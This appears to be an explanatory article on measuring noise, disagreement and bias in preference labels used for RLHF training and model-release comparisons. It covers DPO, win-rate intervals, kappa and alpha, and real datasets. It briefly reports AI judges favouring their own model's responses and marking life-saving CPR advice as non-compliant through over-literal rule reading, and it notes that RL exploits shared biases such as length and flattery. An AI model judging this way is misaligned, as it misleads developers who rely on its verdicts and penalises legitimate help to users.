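# Statistics for deciding whether noisy preference labels can support a training or release decision

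## Preference labels and the two decisions they support

A preference label records which of two responses to the same prompt a person or another AI system judged to be better. Developers of language models collect these labels because nobody has managed to write a formula for a good answer, while most people can pick the better of two. They use the labels to train models through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and to compare finished models. Human judges, called annotators, often disagree, and some labels are slips or guesses. The statistics of label noise measure how common these problems are and how much doubt they leave, so that developers can tell whether the labels are good enough to act on.

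### One pair and its three uses

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) reprint an example in *Diverging Preferences* from MultiPref, a dataset of about 10,000 comparisons with four annotators on each. The prompt asks whether a gold or a silver necklace is better for a gift. One response is a 356-word numbered list of factors to consider, and the other is a 53-word reply that it depends on the person's taste. Suppose an annotator picks the short one. The prompt, the two responses and that choice make a preference pair. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) write this as (x, y₁, y₂, Z) in *How Humans Help LLMs*, where Z is 1 if the annotator chose the first response and 0 if they chose the second.

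A preference label is relative. Lambert (2025) notes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the chosen response is better than the alternative but often not correct, and that a pair of two wrong answers can still be useful. Many interfaces also ask how strong the preference is, but developers commonly reduce the rating to a win or loss before training.

In classic RLHF the pair goes first to a reward model, usually a copy of the language model with a new output that gives each response a score r. The Bradley–Terry model turns two scores into a probability:

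$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}} = \sigma\big(r(A) - r(B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Equal scores give 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Training on the necklace pair raises the short answer's score against the long one's. The developer then has the language model write fresh responses, scores them with the reward model, and uses reinforcement learning to make high-scoring responses more likely, with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting point. (The same formula can rank whole models from votes, in which case the scores are estimates with an uncertainty of their own.)

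Direct preference optimisation (DPO) leaves out the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, train the language model on the pairs themselves, with this loss for each pair:

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left( \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)} \right)$$

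Here y_w is the chosen response, y_l is the rejected one, π is the probability that the model in training gives to a response, π_ref is the probability from a frozen reference copy, and β controls how far the model may move from that copy. The loss falls as the model favours the short necklace answer over the long one more strongly than the copy does. A wrong label swaps y_w and y_l, so the training update moves the model in the opposite direction. Updates are larger when the model's current ordering contradicts the label, so a wrong label on an easy pair, one the model already orders correctly, gets more weight than a correct label on the same pair would.

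The third use needs no training. If the two responses come from an old model and a new one, the share of labels that favor the new model is its win rate. Anthropic reported in its 2026 announcement of Claude Sonnet 4.6 that early users of its coding tool preferred the model to its predecessor, Sonnet 4.5, roughly 70% of the time, and 59% of the time to the larger Opus 4.5. OpenAI reported in its 2025 announcement of o3-mini that the model had a 56% win rate against o1-mini.

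### Fit to train on, or fit to release on

A developer with a set of preference labels may have to decide whether to train on it. The decision depends on whether the set as a whole will move a model in the right direction, and any single pair matters little. This decision tends to recur. Lambert describes a typical contract in which a vendor delivers weekly batches over six weeks, and the buyer expects to discard more of the early batches than of the late ones.

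The other decision is whether a comparison justifies releasing the new model. This depends on a single number, the win rate, and whether its true value is above 50% or some higher threshold. Votes are rarely the only evidence (Anthropic's announcement also cites benchmarks and safety evaluations), but when a release decision relies on them, the conclusion about the win rate has to be reliable.

Suppose, for illustration, that the 56% win rate OpenAI reported came from 100 independent votes. The preference margin δ, the distance from 50%, is 0.06. A 95% confidence interval is a range computed by a method that would capture the true win rate in about 95 of 100 repetitions of the whole test. Here it is 0.56 ± 1.96 × √(0.56 × 0.44 / 100), or roughly 46% to 66%, so the new model may be anywhere from slightly worse to clearly better.

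Suppose the developer releases the new model only if the whole interval lies above 50%, which takes at least 60 wins in 100 votes. The developer can still make two kinds of error. A false positive is releasing a model that is no better than the old one, which happens about 3% of the time if the two models are equal. A false negative is holding back a model that is better. Power is the probability of avoiding a false negative when the true difference has a stated size. If the true win rate is 56%, the new model wins at least 60 of 100 votes only about 24% of the time, so the rule would miss the improvement in about three tests out of four. With 1,000 votes, 531 wins are enough, and power rises to about 97% while the false-positive rate stays near 3%.

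The calculation so far assumes that every vote is recorded correctly. The flip rate ε is the probability that a recorded label is the opposite of the correct one. If flips are equally likely for both models' wins, the observed win rate is 50% plus (1 − 2ε)δ. With ε = 0.20, a true win rate of 56% appears as 53.6%, and the power of the 1,000-vote test drops from 97% to about 64%. Two equal models still have a 50% win rate at any flip rate, so this kind of noise makes real improvements harder to detect without making false ones more likely.

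### Four sources of disagreement

Not all noise is this easy to handle. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) distinguishes disagreement that is noise, caused by inattention, unclear guidelines or error, from disagreement that is signal because the task calls on personal beliefs and experience. When deciding whether to buy more labels, it helps to divide disagreement a little further, into random mistakes, inattention, close calls and systematic bias.

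People usually use "label noise" to mean random mistakes, such as misreading a sentence or overlooking a wrong step in a calculation. If annotators make these mistakes independently and ε is below one half, collecting more labels per pair and taking the majority quickly reduces the error. At ε = 0.20, a majority of three annotators is wrong on about 10% of pairs and a majority of five on about 6%. Extra labels help less when annotators tend to miss the same well-hidden error, because their mistakes are then not independent.

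Inattention produces errors that look similar to honest mistakes. Liu and colleagues model it as a mixture in which an annotator labels a share q of pairs carefully and the rest by coin flip. On a pair with a clear answer, half of the coin flips are correct, so the flip rate is ε = (1 − q)/2. An annotator who is careful 80% of the time therefore has a flip rate of 10% even without honest mistakes. More labels average this noise out too, though the buyer pays as much for a random label as for a careful one. The model is a simplification, because inattentive answers may not be random. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) lists fatigue, order effects and low-effort answering among the things that shift responses over time, and a tired annotator may well click the left-hand response every time. This amounts to a coin flip if the software shuffles the sides, but it biases the results in the new model's favour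 if that model always appears on the left.

The necklace question is a close call, meaning that careful people split on it and neither answer is a mistake. Close calls are common. When Zhang and colleagues examined disagreements in MultiPref and in HelpSteer2, a similar dataset from Nvidia, they found that differing tastes in length played a part in 38% and 44% of them. Errors in the responses, which annotators may miss or weigh differently, played a part in 14% and 24%. (One disagreement can have several causes.) Over 75% of the disagreements involved matters such as length, complexity or a prompt that left the task open. Collecting more labels on a close call only measures the split more precisely. If 60% of careful people prefer the short answer, 10,000 labels will estimate that share to within about one percentage point, but the other 40% will still not be wrong. Recording them as a flip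 rate of 0.40 would wrongly treat their preference as labeling error. Liu and colleagues cite noise rates above 20% in many preference datasets, but how much of that is error depends on how many close calls those rates include.

When labels are systematically biased, collecting more of them makes matters worse, because they increase confidence in a wrong answer. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) reports a regression of annotators' overall quality scores on ten types of error. Refusals to answer had the most weight, while factual errors and inconsistency had much less, so a response could get a high overall score despite containing a false statement. Lambert adds that annotators also favor length, certain formatting and flattery, and are swayed by a response's opening words. Favoring length is a bias if the developer wanted the label to record accuracy, but perhaps not if the developer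 wanted it to record what users enjoy reading. High agreement doesn't rule out bias, because annotators who share a bias agree with each other, which raises chance-corrected coefficients such as Cohen's kappa and Krippendorff's alpha.

In practice, the labels alone are seldom enough to tell the sources of disagreement apart. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) makes this point about differing opinions, low confidence and poor work, and proposes tracking annotators' mouse movements to see what they read before choosing. Erratic labels can also bias the average. *Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026), which argues that some labels reflect no stable preference, found that the less consistent annotators in a dataset of harm ratings also gave milder ratings. Adding more noise of this kind shifts the average because the errors tend to go in the same direction.

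### Why training and release tolerate noise differently

Training on preference pairs averages over their labels, because the same parameters have to fit thousands of pairs and the model learns what many of them have in common. If the more accurate response should win in each of 100 pairs and ε = 0.20, about 80 labels push the model towards accuracy and 20 push it away. The net push of 60 is weaker than the 100 that clean labels would give, but it is still towards accuracy, and a larger dataset can make up for some of the loss. A developer can therefore often train on one label per pair, even when that label is too unreliable to show which response in the pair is better.

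The same averaging preserves a shared bias. If annotators favour long answers in every batch, that preference is one of the most regular patterns in the data, and reinforcement learning then searches for responses that score well on it. Lambert warns that such biases pass easily to the final model. Labels can also hide disagreement, because developers usually reduce several annotators' labels to the majority's choice, which records a three-to-one split the same way as a unanimous vote. Zhang and colleagues found that reward models scored one response above the other by about as much on divided pairs as on pairs where the annotators agreed. Training on every individual label instead of the majority's choice did not fix this. A language model tuned on such scores will learn one group's preference as if everyone shared it.

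A release test tolerates much less noise because it asks about a single difference, often of a few points, which random flips shrink. More votes can restore the lost statistical power, but they can't remove a bias the voters share. Suppose the old and new models are equally good, but the new one writes longer answers. On one pair in ten, the voters choose the longer answer regardless of its content, and they split evenly on the rest. The new model's expected win rate is then 0.9 × 50% + 10% = 55%. With 1,000 votes, the interval runs from about 52% to 58%, and the release rule described above would approve the model almost 90% of the time. With 10,000 votes, it would approve the model almost every time. The rule's 3% false-positive rate accounts only for chance error, not for this shared bias.

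Labels of the same quality can therefore support one decision but not the other. A 20% flip rate may be tolerable in a training set of 50,000 pairs and still leave a 1,000-vote comparison undecided. Adding more labels does not reduce shared bias in either case, so the developer has to look for it by other means, such as comparing responses of equal length.

### Labels from AI judges

Developers now get much of their preference data by prompting language models to choose between two responses. Lambert estimates that a human preference label costs a dollar or more and an AI label less than a cent, and offers the rule of thumb that human data is noisy with little bias, while AI data has little noise but a lot of bias. If that is roughly right, using AI labels reduces noise, which averaging can remove, but adds bias, which averaging cannot. A model asked to judge the same pair ten times will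 give much the same opinion each time, so a confidence interval that counts those answers as ten independent votes will be far too narrow.

AI judges therefore raise the same questions about flips, close calls and shared bias. Language models tend to prefer their own responses to those of other models, which is a problem when a developer uses one to decide whether to release its successor. AI judges also disagree on ambiguous prompts, which *Beyond Consensus* notes they interpret using different strategies. Zhang and colleagues found that AI judges consistently picked a winner even on pairs where people disagree, and that this penalized models for asking users to clarify unclear requests or for declining unsafe ones.

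## What agreement coefficients reveal about label error

Developers rarely know the correct label for a preference pair, so they can't count errors directly. Instead, they can have two annotators label some of the same pairs separately and measure the share of labels that match, called the observed agreement, A. Estimating a flip rate from A requires a simple correction for chance and an assumption, often false, about how annotators make mistakes.

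### Kappa and alpha from one table

Two people who label by coin flip agree on half of all pairs, so 50% agreement is no evidence of care. Chance agreement climbs further when one answer is much more common than the other. Artstein and Poesio (2008), in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, a survey of the coefficients that correct for this, work through a table of 100 items that two people sorted into two categories. Here are their counts, recast as votes between an old model and a new one:

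| | Annotator 1 chose old | Annotator 1 chose new | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator 2 chose old | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Annotator 2 chose new | 10 | 50 | 60 |
| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

The annotators agree on 20 + 50 = 70 pairs, so A = 0.70. Cohen's kappa compares this with the agreement they would reach if each kept the same overall habits but voted without looking at the pair. Both would then choose the old model on 0.30 × 0.40 = 12% of pairs and the new one on 0.70 × 0.60 = 42%, which makes the chance agreement A_e = 0.54. Kappa is the agreement above chance as a share of the most possible:

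$$\kappa = \frac{A - A_e}{1 - A_e} = \frac{0.70 - 0.54}{1 - 0.54} \approx 0.35$$

A value of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more than chance, and a negative value means less than chance.

Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement. The observed disagreement D_o is 0.30. For the expected disagreement D_e, the calculation pools all 200 labels (70 for the old model and 130 for the new) and takes the probability that two labels drawn from the pool differ:

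$$D_e = \frac{2 \times 70 \times 130}{200 \times 199} \approx 0.457, \qquad \alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e} = 1 - \frac{0.30}{0.457} \approx 0.34$$

The two values are nearly equal, as they usually are. Kappa estimates chance agreement for these two annotators in particular, while alpha estimates it for any annotators drawn from the same pool. Artstein and Poesio therefore prefer alpha when a developer double-labels a small sample to judge a large dataset in which most items have a single label, as is common with preference data. They add that the choice matters less with more annotators. In their study with 18 annotators, pooling the labels instead of using each annotator's own label distribution changed the coefficient only from the fourth decimal place on.

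Alpha also works with any number of annotators and with missing labels, because D_o only needs items that have at least two labels. It can count some disagreements as worse than others, which suits interfaces that record how strong a preference is, but the choice of weights can change the result considerably. In *Beyond Training*, a 2026 proposal for classifying methods of AI governance, two raters scored seven items on a four-point scale, agreeing exactly on five and differing by one point on two. Weighted kappa, which also counts some disagreements as worse than others, was 0.74 when the penalty grew with the square of the distance and 0.63 when it grew in proportion to the distance. When every disagreement counted equally, kappa was 0.53.

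### From agreement to a flip rate

The table above records votes by model, and the new model's popularity pushes chance agreement above one half. The same votes can also be recorded by position, as "first response" or "second response". If the software shuffles the positions, an annotator who doesn't favour one side will choose the first response about half the time. Chance agreement is then 1/2 as long as this holds for at least one of the two annotators. A mild preference for one side hardly matters: if both choose the first response on 55% of pairs, chance agreement is 50.5%. So for shuffled pairs

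$$\kappa = \frac{A - 1/2}{1 - 1/2} = 2A - 1$$

The 70 agreements in the table now give κ = 0.40 instead of 0.35, although no votes have changed. Alpha has the same value apart from a tiny correction for sample size.

Now suppose that every pair has a correct answer, that each annotator gets it wrong with the same probability ε, and that their errors are independent. The annotators agree when both are right or both are wrong:

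$$A = (1-\varepsilon)^2 + \varepsilon^2 = 1 - 2\varepsilon + 2\varepsilon^2$$

$$\kappa = 2A - 1 = 1 - 4\varepsilon + 4\varepsilon^2 = (1 - 2\varepsilon)^2, \qquad \varepsilon = \frac{1 - \sqrt{\kappa}}{2}$$

With A = 73%, κ is 0.46, its square root is about 0.68, and ε is about 0.16. Under these assumptions, each annotator is right about 84% of the time, even though they agree on only 73% of pairs and kappa is below one half. People often confuse accuracy, agreement and kappa. Craggs and McGee Wood (2005) criticize a coding manual for presenting kappa as a way to assess labelling accuracy, which it isn't.

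If inattentive annotators label a share q of the pairs carefully and guess at random on the rest, their flip rate is (1 − q)/2 and κ equals q². A kappa of 0.46 would then mean that each annotator paid attention to 68% of the pairs. If the two annotators have different flip rates, κ is the product (1 − 2ε₁)(1 − 2ε₂). The same kappa of 0.46 could therefore come from one perfect annotator and one who is wrong on 27% of pairs, for an average error rate of 13.5%.

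In *TripScore*, Qu, Xiao and colleagues (2025) apply a version of this conversion to judgments by travel experts, who compared pairs of itineraries and could also reject both. The formula changes slightly because, with three possible answers, two experts can both be wrong and still disagree. The experts agreed on 71.7% of pairs, which converts to an accuracy of about 84%. Qu and colleagues checked the model by using it to predict how often all three experts who judged a pair would agree. The predicted and observed rates were both about 59%.

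The match is weak evidence for the model because it is close to automatic. When three people have an average pairwise agreement of 71.7%, the share of pairs on which all three agree must be 57.5% plus half the share on which all three gave different answers. That last share was small, so almost any account of the experts' errors would have produced a similar match.

### The interval around kappa

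Kappa comes from a sample, and small samples leave it vague. For shuffled pairs its standard error is twice that of A. With 500 doubly labelled pairs and A = 0.73:

$$\kappa \pm 1.96 \times 2\sqrt{\frac{A(1-A)}{N}} = 0.46 \pm 1.96 \times 2\sqrt{\frac{0.73 \times 0.27}{500}} \approx 0.46 \pm 0.08$$

The 95% interval for κ runs from about 0.38 to 0.54, which corresponds to flip rates from 0.19 down to 0.13. With 100 pairs, the interval for κ would be about 0.29 to 0.63. Narrowing it to 0.42 to 0.50 would take 2,000 pairs.

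No such formula exists for alpha, whose sampling distribution is unknown, so Krippendorff recommends bootstrapping. The analyst draws 500 pairs at random from the 500 in the sample, allowing repeats and keeping all the labels on each pair together, and computes alpha. The analyst repeats this a few thousand times and reports the range that holds the middle 95% of the results. If several pairs share a prompt, drawing whole prompts is safer.

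Some reports state only that agreement was significantly better than chance. Cohen dismissed this as trivial when he introduced kappa in 1960. With 500 pairs, a kappa of 0.09 is enough for significance, even though it corresponds to a flip rate of 35% under the assumptions above.

Neither method accounts for which pairs are chosen for double-labeling. *Not Self-Decidable*, a 2026 paper on AI systems that check other AI systems, compared the verdicts of four models. Kappa between any two models was between 0.92 and 0.99 on material with clear answers, and between 0.20 and 0.50 on regulatory text. A developer who double-labels an easy batch will get a narrow interval around an estimate that doesn't apply to the rest of the data.

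### Two datasets with the same kappa

The conversion to ε = 0.16 treated every disagreement as an annotator error. Consider two datasets of shuffled pairs, both with κ = 0.46. In the noisy dataset, every pair has a correct answer, and each annotator gets it wrong 16% of the time. In the divided dataset, annotators are unanimous on 46% of pairs, and the other 54% are close calls on which each vote is effectively a coin flip. Annotators agree on all of the unanimous pairs and half of the close calls, so A = 0.46 + 0.54 × 0.5 = 0.73, the same as in the noisy dataset.

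Buying a third vote on every pair doesn't help. Three votes between two options can only split 3–0 or 2–1. In a 3–0 split every two annotators agree, and in a 2–1 split one of the three possible couples does. If U is the share of unanimous pairs,

$$A = U + \frac{1-U}{3}, \qquad U = \frac{3A - 1}{2} = \frac{3 \times 0.73 - 1}{2} = 0.595$$

Any dataset with A = 0.73 has 59.5% unanimous pairs, whatever produced the disagreement. With five votes the two datasets finally come apart:

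| Split of five votes | Noisy dataset | Divided dataset |
|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 42% | 49% |
| 4–1 | 40% | 17% |
| 3–2 | 18% | 34% |

With five votes per pair, occasional mistakes mostly leave one dissenter, while coin flips usually produce a 3–2 split. The share of 3–2 splits therefore distinguishes the two datasets better than the unanimity rate does. On 200 pairs, it should be about 13–24% in the noisy dataset and 27–40% in the divided one. That takes 1,000 votes, as many as labelling 500 pairs twice. Even four votes per pair help a little, since 2–2 splits would occur on 11% of pairs in the noisy dataset and 20% in the divided one.

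Collecting more votes per pair helps in the noisy dataset, where a majority of five votes is wrong on only about 3% of pairs. In the divided dataset, more votes don't help with over half of the pairs, and the money would be better spent on new prompts or clearer instructions.

Even with unlimited votes, we couldn't tell whether the 54% of pairs with evenly split votes are matters of taste or have correct answers that the annotators can't recognise, such as two long proofs that only a mathematician could check. If the pairs do have correct answers, half of their labels are wrong, and the overall flip rate is 27%. A kappa of 0.46 is therefore compatible with a flip rate of 16%, a flip rate of 27%, or no errors on the pairs that have a right answer. Real datasets probably contain a mix of these cases. In general, when some pairs are harder than others, the formula underestimates the average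 flip rate.

### Errors that annotators share

Annotators tend to mislabel the same hard pairs, which violates the assumption that their errors are independent. A shared bias violates it more severely because it raises both agreement and error.

The noisy dataset above had κ = 0.46 and a flip rate of 16%. Suppose that on one pair in five the worse response is longer and sounds more confident, and both annotators always prefer it. On the remaining pairs they behave as before. They now agree on 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.73 = 78% of pairs, and κ rises to 0.57. The true flip rate has doubled to 33%, but the formula estimates 12%, so a manager who watched only κ would conclude that the labels had improved.

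Agreement between two annotators gives a lower bound on their average flip rate but no useful upper bound. If every pair has a correct answer, exactly one label is wrong on each pair where they disagree. With 27% disagreement, their average flip rate must therefore be at least 13.5%, however their errors are related.

Stricter guidelines can raise agreement without improving accuracy. *Not Self-Decidable* points to psychiatry, which rewrote its diagnostic criteria as explicit decision rules because clinicians disagreed so much. Critics have argued since that reliability and validity came apart: clinicians might apply a checklist consistently even if it picks out the wrong patients. (The rules didn't always deliver consistency either. In the field trials of the current American manual, agreement was questionable or worse for nine diagnoses.)

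AI judges have failed in a similar way. In *SpecEval*, Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues (2025) had language models check other models' responses against the behavioural rules that developers publish. Under one OpenAI rule, the assistant should help prevent imminent harm, but also admit its lack of expertise and keep its advice generic. The judges marked several models as non-compliant for explaining how to perform CPR, even though the explanation might save a life. Ahmed and colleagues blame both the wording of the rule and the judges' literal reading of it. Judges that all read the rule literally would agree with each other, so a high kappa would not reveal the problem.

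Agreement between repeated runs of one model is even weaker evidence. Granqvist, Mercado and Genheden (2026), in *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery*, ran each of four AI judges three times on the same answers from a chemistry assistant. The most consistent judge had a kappa of 0.92 between runs, using a version of the coefficient for more than two sets of labels. Five human experts had a kappa of 0.54 among themselves. Putting 0.92 into the flip-rate formula would give an error rate of 2%, but that estimate is invalid because the runs are not independent.

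### Why a rare category lowers kappa

Shared errors make kappa too flattering. With a rare category the usual complaint is the reverse. Suppose two annotators mark 1,000 responses as safe or unsafe, each calls 95% of them safe, and they agree on 92%. Chance agreement is 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905, so

$$\kappa = \frac{0.92 - 0.905}{1 - 0.905} \approx 0.16$$

Statisticians call this the prevalence effect, and some consider it a paradox that 92% agreement can produce such a low kappa. The counts help explain it. Each annotator marks 50 responses as unsafe, and they disagree on 80 responses, so only 10 are marked unsafe by both. When one annotator marks a response as unsafe, the other agrees one time in five. Artstein and Poesio show that kappa is close to this proportion when a category is rare, and they defend the low value because reliable annotators should be able to tell the categories apart.

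The flip-rate formula from the previous pages does not apply here, because it assumes a chance agreement of one half. We can instead estimate ε directly from A. If flips are independent and equally likely in both directions, ε ≈ 0.04, so about 96% of the labels would be correct. But under the same assumptions, only about 1% of the responses are truly unsafe, and roughly five out of six "unsafe" labels are mistakes. The dataset could be used to show that unsafe responses are uncommon, but it would be nearly useless for teaching a model to recognise them.

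In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) gave AI judges the same exchanges in six languages and measured how often each judge repeated its verdict. Cohere's Command-A had 98.67% overlap and an alpha of 0.09 when judging whether responses were safe. Claude Haiku 4.5 had 98.74% overlap and an alpha of 0.97 when judging whether responses explained their decision. The alphas differ despite nearly identical overlap because the less common verdict was extremely rare for Command-A and fairly frequent for Haiku, so only Haiku had shown that it could repeatedly tell the cases apart. Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend reporting both overlap and alpha, since a low alpha on skewed labels may also reflect a lack of cases to test the judge on.

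Kappa carries no information when a rater gives every item the same label. If only one rater does this, observed and chance agreement are equal and κ is exactly 0. *How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models?*, a 2026 review of AI models for satellite data, has an example in which two raters agreed on 13 of 14 models. It also lists κ = 0 for an attribute on which they agreed on all 14. That entry should be blank, because the formula divides zero by zero when every label is the same. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), in its advice on calibrating automated graders, also says that kappa is undefined in this case rather than perfect.

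The satellite review prefers Gwet's AC1, a coefficient whose chance correction shrinks as labels become more lopsided. On the 1,000 safety labels above, AC1 would be about 0.91, which fairly describes how often the annotators agree but hides their failure to agree on what is unsafe. The full table of counts is more useful than either coefficient.

Preference pairs usually avoid the prevalence effect if the developer records votes by shuffled position. If the developer records them by model instead, the effect appears in lopsided comparisons, because when a new model wins 95% of the time, "new model" is as common a label as "safe" was above.

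### Where 0.6, 0.667 and 0.8 come from

Most reports on labelled data compare their coefficient with one of three cut-offs. On shuffled pairs with independent, equal flips, they translate as follows, with the running example for comparison:

| Coefficient | Observed agreement | Flip rate | Customary reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.46 | 73% | 0.16 | "Moderate" |
| 0.60 | 80% | 0.11 | "Substantial" from here |
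| 0.667 | 83% | 0.09 | Tentative conclusions allowed from here |
| 0.80 | 90% | 0.05 | Good reliability from here |

The 0.6 boundary comes from a scale that Landis and Koch published in 1977, which divides kappa into steps of 0.2, from "slight" through "fair", "moderate" and "substantial" to near-perfect agreement. Artstein and Poesio note that it resembles the conventions for interpreting correlation coefficients and that many medical researchers find it appropriate. The terms are still in common use. Granqvist and colleagues, for example, call their experts' agreement substantial on one criterion, at 0.63, and slight to fair on three others. But the scale's categories don't depend on how the labels will be used. They can also be sensitive to small choices. Agreement in *Beyond Training* was "substantial" or "moderate" depending on the weighting, and changing one of the seven ratings would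 have moved the weighted kappa from 0.74 to 0.87.

Krippendorff's cut-offs came from content analysis, where researchers code texts by hand and then look for correlations between the codes. *Reliability Measurement without Limits* (Reidsma and Carletta, 2008) traces the 0.8 cut-off to a remark in his 1980 textbook that correlations tended to be insignificant when the codes had a reliability below 0.8. He allowed tentative conclusions between 0.667 and 0.8, though Artstein and Poesio describe his original wording as very cautious. By 2004 he regarded even 0.8 as a low standard. Although he meant the cut-offs for alpha and for a different use of the data, they reached language technology through *Assessing agreement on classification tasks* (Carletta, 1996), which urged the field to adopt kappa.

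Fixed cut-offs for agreement coefficients have proved hard to apply. *Better Than Their Reputation?*, a 2012 study in which students judged the relevance of search results, found that a cut-off of 0.8 would have eliminated every assessment. Much looser cut-offs still removed 17 of 30 sets of assessments at a kappa of 0.4 and 11 at an alpha of 0.1. Sampling error can also make the result unclear, since an estimate of 0.78 with a margin of 0.05 on either side is consistent with a true value above or below 0.8. The choice of coefficient can matter too. Artstein and Poesio constructed a table on which kappa is 0.801 and its closest relative is 0.7995. They say that only values above 0.8 ensured reasonable quality in their own projects, but they accept that others have built useful datasets at around 0.7, and they doubt that one cut-off can suit every purpose.

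Reidsma and Carletta object, more fundamentally, that the kind of disagreement matters more than the amount when training a model. To test this, they simulated data with known correct labels. They generated 3,000 items, each with one feature and one of five labels, and then corrupted the labels to imitate annotators. They trained a neural network on 2,000 of the corrupted items and scored it on the other 1,000, once against the corrupted labels and once against the correct ones. They repeated this for 200 levels of corruption, from κ = 0 to κ = 1, and for eight strengths of the relation between feature and label.

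When the simulated annotators made random errors, the network learned the true pattern even at very low values of kappa. Its real accuracy was higher than its measured accuracy, because some of its correct answers counted as wrong against faulty test labels. Likewise, at ε = 0.16, a reward model that orders 80% of preference pairs correctly will match only about 70% of single human labels.

In the other condition, annotators overused one of the five labels, and the network learned to do the same. The test labels had the same bias, so measured accuracy was higher than real accuracy. When the relation between feature and label was very strong, this began once kappa fell below about 0.55. With moderate and strong relations, it happened at kappa values the field considers tolerable, and with a weak relation it could happen even above 0.8. A dataset can therefore pass the strictest usual cutoff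 and still produce a model whose measured accuracy is too high. The simulation was small and its network had only one input. Language models are far more complex, but they can learn consistent labeling errors in the same way.

Artstein and Poesio accept the result but still consider agreement relevant. They argue that a model may well learn something from inconsistent labels, but the developer still needs evidence that what the model learned corresponds to anything real. The two positions are compatible for preference labels. Annotator disagreement is worth investigating when kappa is low, but a high kappa isn't enough to show that the dataset is fit to train on.

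Sometimes the coefficient rules out random error as the explanation for disagreement. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), three expert raters scored AI responses to mental-health questions. Their alpha for how well the responses kept to appropriate boundaries had a confidence interval from −0.24 to −0.16. Random errors can lower alpha to zero, the level expected by chance, but not below it. The paper attributes the disagreement to principled differences between clinical frameworks. If so, averaging the scores would produce a standard that none of the experts holds.

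Usually the pattern is less obvious, and the developer has to search the disagreements for it. The developer can start simply, by comparing how often each annotator uses each label. Granqvist and colleagues found that their five experts each marked between 1 and 13 of the same 30 outputs as falling short of the assistant's intended scope, suggesting that they read the instructions differently. Reidsma and Carletta suggest testing whether two annotators' labels are related on the items where they disagree. That test doesn't work on preference pairs, because annotators who disagree about two options always make opposite choices.

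A version of the test that works uses a feature of the responses, such as length. If flips are random and equally common for both annotators, each will have chosen the longer response in about half of the disagreements. In the running example, 500 pairs with 73% agreement leave 135 disagreements, and the share would usually fall between about 42% and 58% by chance. If one annotator chose the longer response in 90 of the 135, or 67%, the two annotators differ in how much they favor length, and a model could learn that difference. The test can't detect a liking for long answers that both annotators share, because it produces no disagreements to count. Finding it takes evidence from outside their labels, such as pairs with known answers.

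## Agreement and consistency measured in real preference datasets

In early work on RLHF, two people comparing the same responses agreed on roughly two-thirds to four-fifths of pairs. *Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback* (Stiennon et al., 2020) reports that OpenAI researchers agreed with each other on about 73% of pairs of summaries. The contractors who labelled data for InstructGPT also agreed on about 73%, according to *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022). *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai et al., 2022) reports about 63% agreement between crowdworkers and Anthropic researchers. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zheng et al., 2023) found that on MT-Bench, a set of two-turn test questions, people agreed on 81% of pairs when ties were excluded and 63% when they were included.

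Developers of later datasets that record preference strength usually report weighted kappa with squared penalties, which is not comparable with a kappa on wins and losses. Zhang and colleagues report a weighted kappa of 0.268 for MultiPref. On about 39% of the pairs, annotators disagreed about which response was better and at least one had more than a slight preference. The same paper gives 0.389 for HelpSteer2, while Nvidia's own paper, *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), reports 0.489 for the raw preferences. The two papers may have counted different pairs, since one describes a dataset of 12,000 and the other kept about 9,000 after its first round of filtering.

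### Inside a coefficient of 0.35

Chang, Mao and Qi (2026), in *PADMÉ*, publish enough detail for readers to see what produced a low coefficient. They wanted test data for AI judges, so they had language models act as customer-service agents, with instructions to do well, acceptably or badly on one criterion (friendliness, clarity or solving the customer's problem). Six software engineers and computer scientists at Uniphore, where Chang and colleagues work, then compared 150 pairs of transcripts. Each of two three-person panels judged 75 pairs and had to pick a winner each time.

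Alpha was 0.35, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 0.45. All three annotators agreed on 77 of the 150 pairs, or 51%. Agreement between two annotators on the same panel ranged from 56% to 81%, and kappa from 0.12 to 0.63, so alpha averages over pairs of annotators who agreed to very different degrees.

If errors are independent and every pair has a correct answer, three kappas are enough to estimate three flip rates, because each kappa is the product of two annotators' values of 1 − 2ε. The first panel had kappas of 0.63, 0.32 and 0.41, so for its first member

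$$(1-2\varepsilon_1)^2 = \frac{\kappa_{12}\,\kappa_{13}}{\kappa_{23}} = \frac{0.63 \times 0.32}{0.41} \approx 0.49, \qquad \varepsilon_1 \approx 0.15$$

The same calculation gives about 0.05 for the second annotator and 0.27 for the third. These estimates are rough because they come from 75 pairs, and the assumption behind them may be wrong. The third annotator may be careless, or may have a different idea of what makes an agent friendly or clear.

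Annotators also marked each choice as a guess, a leaning or certain. When two panel members were both certain, they agreed 78% of the time, compared with 61% otherwise. Self-reported doubt is therefore of some use in deciding which labels to trust.

### How filtering raises reported agreement

Many published agreement coefficients were calculated after the dataset's makers had removed disagreements. For *HelpSteer2* (2024), about 1,000 annotators rated responses from 0 to 4, and weighted kappa for helpfulness was initially 0.465. The vendor then had people review every annotation at least twice and ran automated checks, which raised kappa to 0.706. Kappa for the final dataset was 0.791.

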